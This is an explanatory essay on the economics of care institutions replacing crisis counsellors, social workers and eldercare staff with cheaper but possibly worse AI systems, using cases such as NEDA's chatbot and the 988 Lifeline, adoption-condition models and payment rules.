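# Replacing human care workers with cheaper, lower-quality AI

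## What counts as replacing care workers with something cheaper and worse?

Crisis lines, social service agencies and eldercare providers have begun to give software some of the work that trained staff used to do. The software can cost far less per contact than a person, but it may also do the job less well. Staff say this has happened at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health insurer and hospital group. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a licensed clinical social worker there, used to screen patients who needed mental health care in conversations of 10 to 15 minutes. In an interview quoted in Futurism's *Human Touch*, Marcucci-Morris says that unlicensed operators following a script took over this screening, or patients made an "e-visit" and an app sorted their cases. This is a worker's account, given during a labour dispute, and it does not establish whether patients are worse off. Some may wait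 less than before, while others may be in danger that a clinician would have heard in their voice but a form would not detect.

An institution replaces care workers with something cheaper and worse when it saves money by moving their work to a machine and leaves its clients worse off. The savings show up in a budget, but it is harder to establish that clients are worse off, because care can get worse in several ways and few people can observe any of them.

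### What care workers do, who pays them and what wages cost

Crisis counsellors talk by phone, text or web chat with people who are suicidal or in acute distress. They offer support, refer the person to local services and, if necessary, call the emergency services. In the United States, more than 200 independent centres do this work through one number, the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline. *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026), a review by the health policy research group KFF, reports that they received 23.3 million contacts between the launch in July 2022 and March 2026.

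Callers pay nothing. State governments spent $436.5 million on the centres in fiscal year 2024, according to NRI's *State Mental Health Agency Financing Behavioral Health Crisis Services, 2025* (2026). Where states could identify the source, 43% came from their own general funds and 38% from the federal mental health agency, SAMHSA. Vibrant Emotional Health (2021), the nonprofit that ran the network, estimated before the launch that a contact would cost $79, assuming 20 minutes of conversation and an all-paid staff. The estimate is old and Vibrant did not separate wages from other costs, but most of the cost drivers in its model are staff time: the length of the conversation, 105 hours of initial training, and 15 hours a month of coaching, debriefing and further training.

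Social workers assess what a family or an adult needs, investigate reports of abuse and neglect, arrange services, and screen patients in clinics like Kaiser's. Governments pay for most of their work in child protection and adult services. It is hard to say what share of spending goes to wages, because an agency's budget combines caseworkers' pay with the benefits, foster placements and care packages the agency buys for clients.

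Eldercare is the largest and best documented of the three settings. Aides and nursing assistants help people eat, dress, wash, move about and use the toilet. *Direct Care Workers in the United States* (2025), by the research and advocacy group PHI, counts nearly 5.4 million of these workers, with a median wage of $17.36 an hour, though many of them support younger disabled people. Labour makes up roughly three quarters of the cost of care. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, treats 72.0% of a skilled nursing facility's costs as labour-related for fiscal year 2027, a somewhat broader category than wages, according to HFMA's *FY 2027 Skilled Nursing Facility PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026). In England, the Homecare Association (2026), which represents providers and lobbies for higher fees, puts the minimum lawful price of an hour of homecare at £34.42. Of that,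 £26.17, or 76%, goes on employing the careworker. Only £12.71 pays for time with the client, and the rest of the employment cost covers such things as travel, waiting, holidays and tax.

An institution that wants to spend much less on care has to spend less on people. It may also be unable to find enough of them. PHI projects 9.7 million openings in American direct care between 2024 and 2034, all but about 770,000 of them to replace workers who leave. England's adult social care sector had around 96,000 vacancies in 2025/26. Healthcare Management's *Social care vacancy rate falls to decade low but challenges ahead* describes the 6.2% vacancy rate as the lowest in ten years but still about three times that of the wider economy. *Workforce and Staffing at 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers* (Matthews, Holliday and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the crisis centres, and 159 of 206 replied. Only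 29% called themselves fully staffed, and 89% had trouble getting the money to hire, according to the summary in AJMC's *Can the 988 Crisis Lifeline Keep Up With Demand* (2026). A machine that does the work of a post nobody would fill displaces no one, so it is necessary to distinguish several things that people call "replacement".

### Four forms of substitution

In **full replacement**, an AI system takes over a service and the institution abolishes the human posts. The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) set out to do this. WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot* reports that NEDA's board chair told helpline staff the organisation would wind down their service in favour of a chatbot. The evidence needed is a comparison of the whole service before and after, including the people who stopped getting in touch.

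**Staff reduction** keeps people in charge of the service but employs fewer of them, on the ground that software covers part of the work. One modelling exercise with AI-based scheduling, cited by the Homecare Association, suggests that grouping homecare visits by neighbourhood could deliver the same calls with 35% fewer careworkers. The association wants to use the freed hours to ease the shortage, but a provider under financial pressure could use the same result to cut posts. Judging such cuts requires knowing whether the software saves the hours its sellers promise and what happens to the workload of the remaining staff. *Technology in care systems* (Hamblin, 2022) gives reason to doubt the promised savings. It describes Japanese care homes where a humanoid robot named Pepper, which its makers marketed as able to run on its own, always needed a member of staff beside it. Careworkers who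 had enjoyed leading the exercise class now stood and copied the robot's movements.

In **automated first contact**, a client deals with a machine first, and it decides whether and when they reach a human. Kaiser's app is an example, if Marcucci-Morris describes it correctly. Crisis text services have used a simpler version for years. The Social Science Research Council describes tools that scan messages for words suggesting high risk, so that the most urgent cases reach a counsellor quickly. Newer proposals go further, and *When AI Listens First* (2026) models a helpline on which a language model both screens callers and gives them emotional support. Satisfaction scores would reveal little about the safety of such a system. The important figures are how often it ranks a person in danger as low risk and how many people give up before they reach anyone.

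**Gap filling** means that AI serves people who would otherwise have received nothing, such as a companion program for an older person whom nobody visits. The comparison is with no service at all, which is a low bar, so most of the dispute is about whether people really had no service and would have continued to have none. The Spanish-language service of 988 shows how easily gap filling can turn into full replacement. Callers wait in the queue until a Spanish-speaking counsellor is free, because the national backup centres work only in English. A machine that answered those callers after a long wait would fill a gap. If the funder then let the Spanish-speaking counsellors go, the same machine would become a full replacement.

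### What "worse" can mean

"Worse" most plainly means a worse average outcome: fewer callers who feel safer at the end of a call, more falls, more families who miss a benefit they could have had. A service can also be worse because it has more rare, catastrophic failures, which an average can hide. In an invented example, 10,000 people call a crisis line. Human counsellors would answer 90% of them and help 60% of those they answer, or 5,400 people. An AI would answer everyone and help 57%, or 5,700 people. The AI does better on average, but it gives ten callers advice that endangers their lives, compared with one for the counsellors. A trial with 300 callers would probably not reveal this, because at a rate of one in a thousand, there is about a 74% chance that it would include no such case.

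Continuity of relationship is the benefit of having the same person come back. A careworker who has washed a man every morning for two years notices when he has stopped eating. This matters a great deal in homecare and in long social work cases, and much less on a crisis line, where the caller usually talks to a stranger anyway. Human services often fail to provide it. Tomorrow's Care's *The Care Workers’ Charity Responds to Skills for Care’s Latest Workforce Report* cites the sector's workforce survey, which put staff turnover in English adult social care at 23.6% in 2025/26. Software can keep a complete record through any amount of turnover, but it is far from obvious that a record can do what the familiar careworker did.

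Dignity concerns how an institution treats a person, whatever the result. Hamblin recounts a study of Silbot, a robot that ran quizzes for residents in Danish and Finnish care settings and booed loudly when they got an answer wrong. Even if the quizzes had sharpened everyone's memory, booing would have been a poor way to treat an old person. Sensors are a more ordinary example of the conflict between outcomes and dignity. *Clear the fog* (Lobont, 2026), a commentary for the Nuffield Trust, a British health think tank, lists products that monitor people's sleep, falls and visits to the toilet. Such a system produces better outcomes than a daily visit, since it might well find someone on the bathroom floor hours before the next careworker was due. But it may be worse for dignity, because a machine logs every visit to the toilet, and some people would rather risk a fall.

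### Why care is hard to buy well

Clients often cannot judge the quality of care even after they have received it. Economists call this kind of service a credence good, because buyers have to take its quality on trust. A caller rated as low risk by a crisis line does not find out what a better counsellor would have noticed, and a claimant wrongly turned down by an agency may never learn of the mistake. According to PHI, more than a third of clients in American long-term care live with dementia, and some of them will not remember the visit that a survey asks them to rate. Inspection only partly makes up for this. The Homecare Association found that in May 2026, 83.5% of England's community social care locations had either never been assessed or had a rating at least four years old.

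The person who receives care also seldom pays for it; a third-party payer (a government, insurer or donor) usually does. Public programmes covered 69.4% of American spending on long-term care in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Who Pays for Long-Term Services and Supports?* (2025), and public bodies fund around 80% of homecare in the UK. For care at home and in the community in the United States, clients themselves pay 9%, according to PHI. The payer does not see the care being given, so it has to judge by what it can count. The Homecare Association complains that British councils mostly count minutes and completed tasks, and that in most areas they have no system for tracking whether clients are doing well. Much of what clients value is therefore noncontractible, meaning that no one can write it into a contract and enforce it.

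People often can't easily leave a bad care provider the way customers leave a bad seller in most markets. A parent under investigation cannot choose another child protection agency, and somebody in crisis who calls for help talks to whoever answers. A frail nursing home resident can move to another home, but the move is hard on them, and the other home may have no bed.

The institutions that buy AI have a similar difficulty. Lobont points out that most British care providers are small and lack the back-office staff to test vendors' claims. The public bodies that commission care are often no better equipped. A provider could therefore adopt a worse system in good faith.

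### Why care keeps getting dearer

The pressure to automate care would exist even if every provider were well run. The economist William Baumol explained why in the 1960s, and the effect is now called Baumol's cost disease. Suppose a factory worker makes ten mugs an hour, a care worker takes half an hour to bathe someone, and both earn $20 an hour. The labour costs $2 per mug and $10 per bath. Over some decades, better machines let the factory worker make twenty mugs an hour, and the factory wage doubles to $40. A bath still takes half an hour, but the care home has to raise its wages too, or its staff will leave for the factory. The labour for a bath now costs $20, while the labour for a mug still costs $2, even though the care home is no less efficient than before. Society as a whole can afford this because it produces more, but anyone paying for care from a fixed budget can buy fewer baths.

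Payers do not always let the price rise as the theory requires. Medicare's 2027 payment update for nursing facilities starts from a cost increase of 3.3% and deducts 0.9 points for productivity growth, which is measured across the whole economy rather than in nursing homes. English councils pay an average of £25 for an hour of homecare, less than the £26.17 that the Homecare Association calculates it costs to employ the careworker. When the price cannot rise, posts go unfilled and visits are hurried. American direct care wages grew by about a fifth after inflation between 2014 and 2024, but PHI finds that they are below those of competing jobs in all 50 states.

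Software that can hold a conversation could make some care work cheaper, as machines did with making mugs. It is the same kind of gain only if the client still gets the same service. Halving the length of a bath would also cut its price, but the client would get less care.

### The fair comparison

The claim that an AI system serves clients worse than people do is a hypothesis that needs testing in each setting. Lobont calls the evidence in social care "piecemeal" and finds it hard to tell real opportunities from publicity. Tests should use current systems. Pepper and Silbot are older than today's language models, so they provide little evidence about what current systems can do. Tests should also compare AI with the human service people actually get, which may fall far short of a skilled, unhurried professional who answers at once.

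KFF Health News reported that NEDA's human helpline could not respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and that some people waited 6 to 11 days for a reply. The 988 line does much better. GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), an audit for Congress, found that counsellors answered about 90% of calls in September 2025, though the rate ranged from 57% to 100% across states and some of the callers who weren't answered had changed their minds. Callers waited just over half a minute on average, but the average wait for texts was over 12 minutes in the worst month.

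These figures do not justify a low standard for replacing the 988 line with AI. KFF cites a study in which suicide deaths among people aged 15 to 34 were about 11% lower than expected in the years after 988 began. The study cannot prove that the line caused the difference. If it did, replacing the line with an AI system could lead to more deaths, even if the system answered every call within a second.

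## When does a worse but cheaper system pay for the institution?

A worse but cheaper system benefits an institution financially when it saves more money than the resulting harm costs the institution. In care, that cost can be small, because clients, their families and other public services bear most of the harm.

### The adoption condition

Suppose a contact with a human worker costs the institution w, and a contact with an AI system costs c. The AI serves the client less well, and L is the client's loss, expressed in money. The institution pays for a fraction θ of that loss, the **internalised share**, and the client and everyone else bear the rest. The institution's share might include handling a second call from someone whom the first call did not help, or losing a bonus from its funder.

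A human contact therefore costs the institution w, and an AI contact costs it c + θL. It adopts the AI when c + θL is less than w, or in other words when:

w − c > θL

Society as a whole bears the entire loss, whoever pays for it, so it gains only when:

w − c > L

If θ is 1, the institution bears the whole loss, so the two conditions are the same and it adopts only systems that are worth having. If θ is lower, some systems save more than the institution's share of the loss but less than the whole loss. The institution adopts these systems even though they leave society worse off.

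Suppose a human contact costs $25 and an AI contact costs $1, the client loses $40 from the AI's lower quality, and the institution bears a fifth of that loss (θ = 0.2). The institution saves $24 and bears $8 of the loss, so it adopts the system and is $16 better off per contact. Society saves the same $24 but loses $40, so it is $16 worse off. The two $16 figures match by coincidence. The institution would keep its human staff only if θ were above 0.6, the $24 saving divided by the $40 loss.

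If the client lost only $15, society would gain $9 per contact and the institution would be right to adopt the system. So a system can do good even when θ is low, but the institution's decision to adopt it is poor evidence that it does.

As human service gets more expensive, a wider range of harmful systems becomes profitable for the institution. Vibrant estimated that a contact with the 988 line cost $79. With c and θ as before, a centre with that cost would profit from any system that did callers less than $390 of harm per contact, although society would lose from any that did them more than $78 of harm.

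L is an average over all contacts, including the rare disasters. A system that matches a human counsellor in 999 contacts out of 1,000 and does $40,000 of harm in the other has an L of $40. People will disagree about the money value of a missed suicide risk or an indignity, and that disagreement cannot be settled by algebra. The institution also acts on its own estimate of L, which may be too low. If θ were 0.7 but managers believed that clients lost $10 per contact rather than $40, they would expect the institution to bear $7 and would adopt a system that actually costs it $28.

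### Where the internalised share comes from

Competition can raise θ to 1 without legal intervention. Suppose a client pays for her own care, can judge its quality, and can easily switch providers. If her provider adopts a system that is worth $40 less to her, she will stay only if the price falls by at least $40. The provider would lose at least $40 in revenue to save $24, so it keeps its staff.

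Care clients often lack all three of these powers, and if they pay nothing there is no price to cut. Something else, such as legal liability or funding terms, then has to make the institution bear the loss. Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny built a well-known model of how contracts can fail to do this. A charity's board may also care about its callers and act as if θ were much higher than the accounts imply, though a large enough deficit can make that hard to keep up.

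### So-so automation and the Walmart objection

In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe a displacement effect, in which machines take over tasks that people used to do. Automation can also make production cheaper, which lets the economy expand and raises the demand for workers in other tasks. **So-so automation** displaces workers but adds little to productivity or to the quality of service, so the added demand is too small to make up for the lost work.

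MIT's *The Work of the Future* (2019), a report by David Autor, David Mindell and Elisabeth Reynolds, gives two examples of worse but cheaper systems. Automated telephone agents can handle only the simplest queries, and self-checkout kiosks shift the cashier's work to customers, who are worse at it. Firms buy both because they save more on wages than customers' annoyance costs them, and some of that annoyance costs them nothing.

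Brown's *The lure of 'so-so technology,' and how to avoid it* reports four reasons Acemoglu gives for why firms invest in such technology. Firms can shift costs to consumers, especially where there is little competition, as among American airlines. They may accept a tiny gain because they do not bear the social cost of displacing workers. They may believe the hype, or they may accept poor results now in order to gather data and be ahead in ten years. The first reason amounts to a low θ. Hype leads managers to underestimate L, and firms that accept poor results now are betting that L will fall.

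Unlike a self-checkout kiosk, an AI counsellor at $1 a contact saves a lot of money. It is so-so only if the loss of quality, L, offsets most of that saving. If L were $23 a contact, for example, society would gain just $1 for each contact the AI took over from a human counsellor.

A cheap, inferior service is not necessarily a failure. If a technology makes a service slightly worse but cuts its price by proportionately more, the MIT report counts that as a rise in productivity. Its example is Walmart, which greatly improved retail productivity by selling lower-quality goods at very low prices with little customer service. The report also concedes that many shoppers might choose self-checkout over paying extra for a clerk.

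The objection is right about Walmart because the shopper who chooses the store also gets the lower price. Her choice shows that the lower price is worth more to her than the quality she gives up. A caller whose crisis line replaces its counsellors makes no such choice, so the number of calls to the new system doesn't show whether L is above or below $24. Adoption might still be a social gain, but establishing that would require measuring outcomes.

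It also matters who gets the saving. With an L of $15 and a θ of 0.2, the institution is $21 better off per contact, while the client and others are $12 worse off. Society gains $9, but the client gains nothing unless the institution spends some of its $21 on her, perhaps on longer opening hours or more staff for the hardest cases. Taxpayers' savings are also a benefit, but they don't compensate the client.

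The Walmart argument works better in the parts of care where clients choose and buy things for themselves. An older person who can judge a fall detector, and buys it with her own money instead of paying for an extra daily visit, has made much the same choice as the Walmart shopper. But clients seldom pay for their own care, so the argument applies to a small part of the sector.

### What checking adds to the cost

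Institutions that buy AI often promise that a person will check its work. Checking raises the cost of each contact and reduces the client's loss. In the example, suppose a supervisor reads every transcript and follows up on mistakes, which costs $9 per contact and prevents $30 of the $40 loss.

| Service | Cost to the institution | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| Human worker | $25 | $25 |
| AI without checking | $1 + $8 = $9 | $1 + $40 = $41 |
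| AI with checking | $1 + $9 + $2 = $12 | $1 + $9 + $10 = $20 |

The checked system is the best of the three for society, and the unchecked system is by far the worst. The institution still prefers the unchecked system, because checking costs it $9 and saves it only $6, its one-fifth share of the $30.

The institution would profit from checking once θ rose above 0.3, which is much easier to reach than the 0.6 needed to bring back the human staff. Society would then go from losing $16 per contact to gaining $5. A modest penalty for bad outcomes could therefore do a lot of good, if checking prevents three quarters of the loss.

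*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, pass it to an AI and accept the result, or pass it to the AI and check the result. She wants the task to succeed but also wants to save effort. The institution has more at stake in success than she does and bears only part of the burden of her effort. Under these assumptions, her work becomes less valuable to the institution when delegating is worthwhile for her but she is not good enough at checking for it to be worthwhile for the institution. This can happen even if she is neither lazy nor mistaken about the AI.

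In one of the paper's illustrative examples, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%. If the worker redoes every task in which she spots an AI error, she has to catch about 38% of the AI's errors to match the 75% she achieves alone.

A better AI can make the result worse. Suppose a worker is so bad at checking the AI's output that she doesn't bother, and doing the task by hand takes her one unit of effort. With the same numbers as before, success is worth 14 units more to her than failure. Accepting the 65% AI's output lowers her chance of success by ten percentage points, an expected loss of 1.4 units. That is more than the effort she would save, so she does the work herself. If the AI improves to 70%, the expected loss is only 0.7 units, so she hands the task over and the success rate drops from 75% to 70%.

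Huang and colleagues also show how to fit the model to real data, using a set of chest X-ray readings. Working alone, one clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 17 of 38 cases (44.7%). With the AI's help, the clinician matched them in 15 cases (39.5%) and took about a third less time. Huang and colleagues offer this as an illustration of the pattern the model describes, but a difference of two cases is far too small to establish that the AI made this clinician less accurate.

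In their model, the institution has the most at stake, but in care the client does. This adds a second gap between how much checking is done and how much is needed. A supervisor watching six AI conversations at once may check less than her employer would like, and her employer may want less checking than the callers need.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this problem to grow across the whole economy. They argue that computing power and accumulated knowledge keep making tasks cheaper to automate, while limited human time and attention keep verification expensive. The worst case, which they call the Runaway Risk Zone, is work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Deploying unchecked systems then becomes "privately rational", because the firm keeps the gains and spreads the risk across everyone else. Booking a home visit is probably safe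 from this, because someone will soon notice a wrong date. Judging whether a caller is in danger is more likely to be affected, because a proper check could take as long as the original conversation and the crisis line may never find out what happened to the caller.

Their argument is theoretical, and cheaper AI does not by itself make checking a worse investment. In the example above, checking costs the institution $9 and saves it $6 whether the AI costs a dollar or a cent. The price matters because cheap AI multiplies the number of contacts that need checking, while the supply of experienced checkers grows slowly or shrinks. Catalini and colleagues point out that people become experts by doing routine work, so automating entry-level jobs reduces the number of future checkers. For example, a crisis line that no longer employs counsellors will eventually have trouble finding supervisors who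 can recognise a dangerous call.

Software might make checking cheaper, for instance by selecting the few transcripts that most need a human reader. The paper warns that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks. This seems to me the weakest point in its pessimistic case, because it depends on how similar the two systems are, which an institution could test on calls that experts have already rated.

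An institution can also give the AI only part of a task. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models firms that choose how accurate a system to pay for. Good accuracy is fairly cheap, but each further improvement costs more than the last, and near-perfect accuracy can cost many times as much. Eventually the next improvement costs more than the labour it saves, so it is often cheapest to let the AI do the part it handles well and keep people for the rest.

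One study modeled automation with computer vision, using 420 tasks and a survey of 3,778 workers and other experts about the accuracy each task requires. In the model, it was worthwhile for individual firms to automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for such tasks, mostly through partial automation. The share rises sharply when one supplier serves a whole economy and spreads the development costs over many customers. This matters for care because a small provider would never build its own system but can easily subscribe to one.

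The result is encouraging for staff, but it depends on the required accuracy. A care home that bears the full cost of missed falls would keep someone to check doubtful alarms. If it bears little of that cost, it can settle for a less accurate detector and employ nobody to check them, and partial automation is then no longer the cheapest choice.

Other models leave out the loss of quality. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) compares the cost of an hour of human work with the cost of computing plus the hours needed to review and correct the AI's output. It assumes that both methods deliver "the same accepted output", so a firm picks the cheaper one. In the terms used here, L is zero, and a replacement that benefits the firm also benefits society. This assumption is reasonable for studying how AI affects employment, and for work such as customer support, where a firm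 can tell whether it has solved the problem. In care, the institution may accept an output that the client would have rejected, so the assumption leaves out the loss to the client.

### Jobs that pay above the market wage

The analysis so far counts the whole wage as a cost to society, which is correct only if displaced workers go on to do something else of equal value. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo 2025, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in May 2026) studies jobs that pay more than the workers could earn elsewhere. Economists call the extra pay a rent. It can come from union contracts, licensing rules or employers paying more to keep staff motivated.

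An employer that automates a job saves the worker's rent, but society does not, because the worker loses what the employer gains. Suppose a worker costs $25 per contact, which includes a rent of 35% on top of the roughly $18.50 her time would be worth in another job. A machine that does the work equally well for $20 saves the employer $5 but costs society about $1.50, so the automation is wasteful even though L is zero.

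Using American data for 1980 to 2016, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation displaced workers from jobs with an average rent of about 35%, and that this waste cancelled 60–90% of automation's productivity gains. Wages fell most among the better-paid members of each affected group, roughly between the 70th and 95th percentiles, which is what we would expect if firms had targeted jobs with high rents.

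This theory does not fit most direct care work very well. Aides and nursing assistants are paid less than workers in competing jobs, so employers have little rent to save. The theory fits licensed or unionised staff better, such as the clinical social workers at Kaiser. Even for them, high pay alone does not prove a rent, because the definition excludes pay for scarce skills and for unpleasant or dangerous work. The data also end in 2016, before language models could do any of this work.

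Low-paid care workers may face a different problem, which the paper mentions in a footnote. An employer with few local competitors for staff may have to raise everyone's pay to attract one more worker. Say a care home employs ten aides at $17 an hour and has to offer $18 to hire an eleventh. If it pays them all the same, the new aide costs it $28 an hour: her own $18 and $1 more for each of the other ten. A machine at $22 an hour would then cost the home less than hiring her, even though she was willing to do the job for $18. Employers with this kind of power would likely have low wages and long-standing vacancies, but fixed public fees would produce them too.

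If the AI costs $1 per contact, rents are unlikely to change the adoption decision, because the AI is much cheaper than the worker's time on any measure. But rents do reduce the benefit to society. In the example where L is $15, a rent of 35% would cut the social gain from $9 to about $2.50.

### What a falling price changes

AI is getting cheaper very quickly. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The estimate covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In one striking case, reported by Roodman and Bye (2026) in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18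 months. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower decline of five- to tenfold a year.

None of these benchmarks involves talking to a suicidal caller or noticing that an old man has stopped eating. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* also warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones seem more brittle and tend to do especially well on benchmarks. The price of performance in care may therefore be falling more slowly than the headline figure suggests. A care provider also has to pay for installation, training and technical support, which may not get cheaper at the same rate.

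Even if the full 13-fold fall reached the provider, it would barely affect the decision in the example. The AI's cost per contact would drop from $1 to 8 cents, raising the saving from $24 to $24.92. Even a free AI would raise the saving only to $25, and the internalised share needed to stop adoption from 0.6 to 0.625. Changes in the client's loss or in the institution's share of it affect the decision much more.

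| Change from the original example | Institution's gain from adopting | Society's gain from adopting |
|---|---|---|
| None | $16.00 | −$16.00 |
| AI becomes 13 times cheaper | $16.92 | −$15.08 |
| AI becomes free | $17.00 | −$15.00 |
| Client's loss falls from $40 to $20 | $20.00 | $4.00 |
| Internalised share rises from 0.2 to 0.7 | −$4.00 | −$16.00 |

With an internalised share of 0.7, the institution would not adopt the AI, so society would avoid the $16 loss. Halving the client's loss would make adoption worthwhile for society. Lowering the AI's price would have neither effect, because the AI already costs so little compared with the worker. Price would have mattered a great deal earlier, when a comparable system might have cost $30 per contact and no institution would have bought it to save money.

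A lower price can still help clients indirectly, by making better systems affordable. Suppose a stronger model would add $2 to the cost of each contact and reduce the client's loss by $9. Society would gain $7, but an institution with a θ of 0.2 would recover only $1.80, so it would keep the weaker model. After a 13-fold fall in price, the upgrade would cost about 15 cents, and the institution would buy it.

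## How do payment rules and contracts reward cost cutting?

Whoever pays a care provider usually sets the terms. Those terms largely determine the internalised share, the part of a client's loss that the provider bears, because the loss affects the provider mainly when it reduces the provider's income. Under some contracts that share is close to zero, even when the buyer wants good care and the provider follows the contract exactly.

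### Cutting corners within the contract

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models a government that wants to provide a service such as a prison or a hospital. The government can employ a manager to run the service or hire a private contractor. Either way, the agreement describes a basic service and a price, but it cannot cover every situation that might arise.

The manager can put effort e into cutting costs. This saves c(e) and lowers quality by b(e), measured in money. Both sides can see the damage, but neither could prove it in court, so no contract can penalise it. The effort itself costs the manager e. Society therefore gains c(e) − b(e) − e, which is largest when one more unit of effort brings in exactly what it costs:

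c′(e) − b′(e) = 1

Here c′ and b′ are the extra saving and the extra damage from that last unit.

A private contractor controls the facility, so it can make cuts without anyone's approval. Because it gets all the savings and bears none of the damage, it continues cutting until one more dollar of effort spent on cost cutting saves only one dollar (c′(e) = 1).

A public employee needs the government's permission to carry out a cost-cutting idea. The government cares about the damage to quality, b, as well as the savings, c, so the two bargain over the net gain, c − b. The government could replace her and still use part of her idea, so she can bargain over only a fraction λ of the net gain, and she gets half of that. She stops putting more effort into finding savings when one more unit of effort would raise her share by only one unit, which happens when (λ/2)(c′ − b′) = 1.

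Suppose c = 20√e, b = 12√e and λ = 0.5, so that every dollar saved destroys 60 cents' worth of quality.

| Who decides | Effort e, and its cost | Saving | Quality lost | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal planner | 16 | 80 | 48 | 16 |
| Private contractor | 100 | 200 | 120 | −20 |
| Public employee | 1 | 20 | 12 | 7 |

The contractor makes a profit of 100 from cuts that leave society 20 worse off. The public employee doesn't cause this harm, but she makes little effort to find savings and misses more than half of the possible gain.

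In care, e can stand for the work of moving tasks from staff to software: choosing a system, rewriting procedures and reorganising jobs. At a low e, software might draft case notes, while at a high e it replaces the counsellors who answer calls. Only the cost of this work to the contractor stops it from cutting further, and AI systems that are easy to install lower that cost. If each unit of e cost half as much, the contractor would choose e = 400 and society's loss would double to 40. The best possible gain would also double, to 32, so it matters more who decides how far to automate when automation is easier.

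Hart and colleagues assume that the quality lost to a cut is never worth more than the money saved. Replacing care workers may well break that assumption, for example if an AI saves $24 per contact but the client loses $40 worth of quality. The ideal amount of cutting is then zero, and the public employee would propose none. The contractor would cut exactly as much as before, because its calculation leaves out b, the value of the lost quality.

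In the model, public employees' restraint in cutting costs depends on a government that gives full weight to quality. A finance director who has to close a deficit by March may approve a cut that such a government would refuse.

### When contracting out still wins

Hiring a contractor is better than using a public employee when cost cuts do little damage to quality. With the other numbers unchanged, the threshold is about 43 cents' worth of quality lost per dollar saved. Rubbish collection is the standard example of such a service. Software that plans care workers' routes might also qualify, but automated assessment of suicide risk probably would not.

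The contractor may also be better at improving the service. In the model, the manager can put a separate effort i into quality, which brings a net benefit β(i). The contractor has to negotiate a higher price for any improvement and gets half the benefit. The public employee gets only λ/2 of it, or a quarter in the example. If β = 20√i, the contractor chooses i = 25, which adds 75 to society's gain, and the employee chooses i = 6.25, which adds 43.75. Society's total gain is now 55 with the contractor and 50.75 with the employee, so contracting out is slightly better, although the contractor still cuts costs far too much.

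An AI company might bring improvements of this kind, such as a helpline that works in forty languages at three in the morning. In the model, quality may be higher or lower under a contractor, but costs are always lower. A contractor's savings are therefore not evidence that it has made the service better or worse.

Many crisis lines and care homes belong to nonprofits, which the original model leaves out. Eggleston (2024), in *Nonprofits and the Scope of Government*, adds them as providers that care about a mission as well as money. Hiring a nonprofit can be the best option if its mission is close enough to the government's that it will keep to the spirit of the contract when something unforeseen happens. Eggleston also adds guaranteed access as a goal and cites a ranking of health services by how valuable it is to guarantee access to them, in which crisis hotlines come 9th, nursing homes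 98th and pharmacies 295th.

The effects of contracting out may depend on the type of service. In the evidence Eggleston cites, contracting out made bus services more efficient but increased deaths when applied to ambulances. A nonprofit's mission offers some protection against corner cutting, but NEDA, a nonprofit, still planned to replace its helpline with a chatbot.

### Paying for what can be counted

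A payer that cannot specify good care may try to reward the parts it can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why this can backfire. In their model, a worker divides limited attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Higher pay for a measured task draws attention away from the others. The harder the other tasks are to measure, the weaker the incentive on the measured one should be, and a fixed wage may be best even when some tasks can be measured well.

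Suppose a crisis line pays a counsellor $8 per call. She can take three 20-minute calls an hour and earn $24, or six 10-minute calls and earn $48. She earns nothing extra for staying on a call another ten minutes, even though the caller might use that time to mention the pills in the house. With a fixed hourly wage, she would have no financial reason to hurry.

The institution that runs the software has to divide its attention, although the software itself does not in this sense. Managers decide whether to spend money on answering calls faster, which the funder measures, or on having experts review difficult calls, which the funder may not measure. A vendor faces the same choice when it tunes its product.

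Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weak ones. A social services agency could pay a software company by results for booking appointments and keep caseworkers on salaries. This works less well in personal care, where the same visit includes both kinds of task. For example, a council can count how many baths a careworker gives but can't count what the careworker notices during them.

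### What the usual payment rules reward

Whether replacing staff is profitable depends heavily on the unit of payment. Suppose a contact takes an hour of staff time that costs $25, software can handle it for $1, and the payer offers about $28.

| The payer pays for | Profit with staff | Profit with software |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's costs plus 12% | $3.00 | $0.12 |
| Each contact, at $28 | $3.00 | $27.00 |
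| Each hour of staff time, at $28 | $3.00 | −$1.00 |

Reimbursing providers for their costs removes the reward for replacing staff, but it also removes the reward for saving money in other ways. American private hospitals used to be paid this way, which Hart and colleagues describe as extremely expensive. Payers later moved to fixed fees, and worries about quality grew.

A fixed fee per day or per client works like the fee per contact. Medicare pays nursing facilities a daily rate, and state Medicaid programmes, which cover people with low incomes, commonly do the same. A home that replaces some night aides with sensors still receives the full rate, as long as it meets the staffing rules.

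English councils mostly buy homecare by the hour, so a provider earns nothing for a visit it replaces with an automated phone call. This should discourage providers from replacing careworkers, but the average rate is too low to cover the cost of employing them, so a provider may shorten visits or hand back the contract. The council does have an incentive to replace visits, because it saves the whole hourly fee when it decides that a sensor will do instead.

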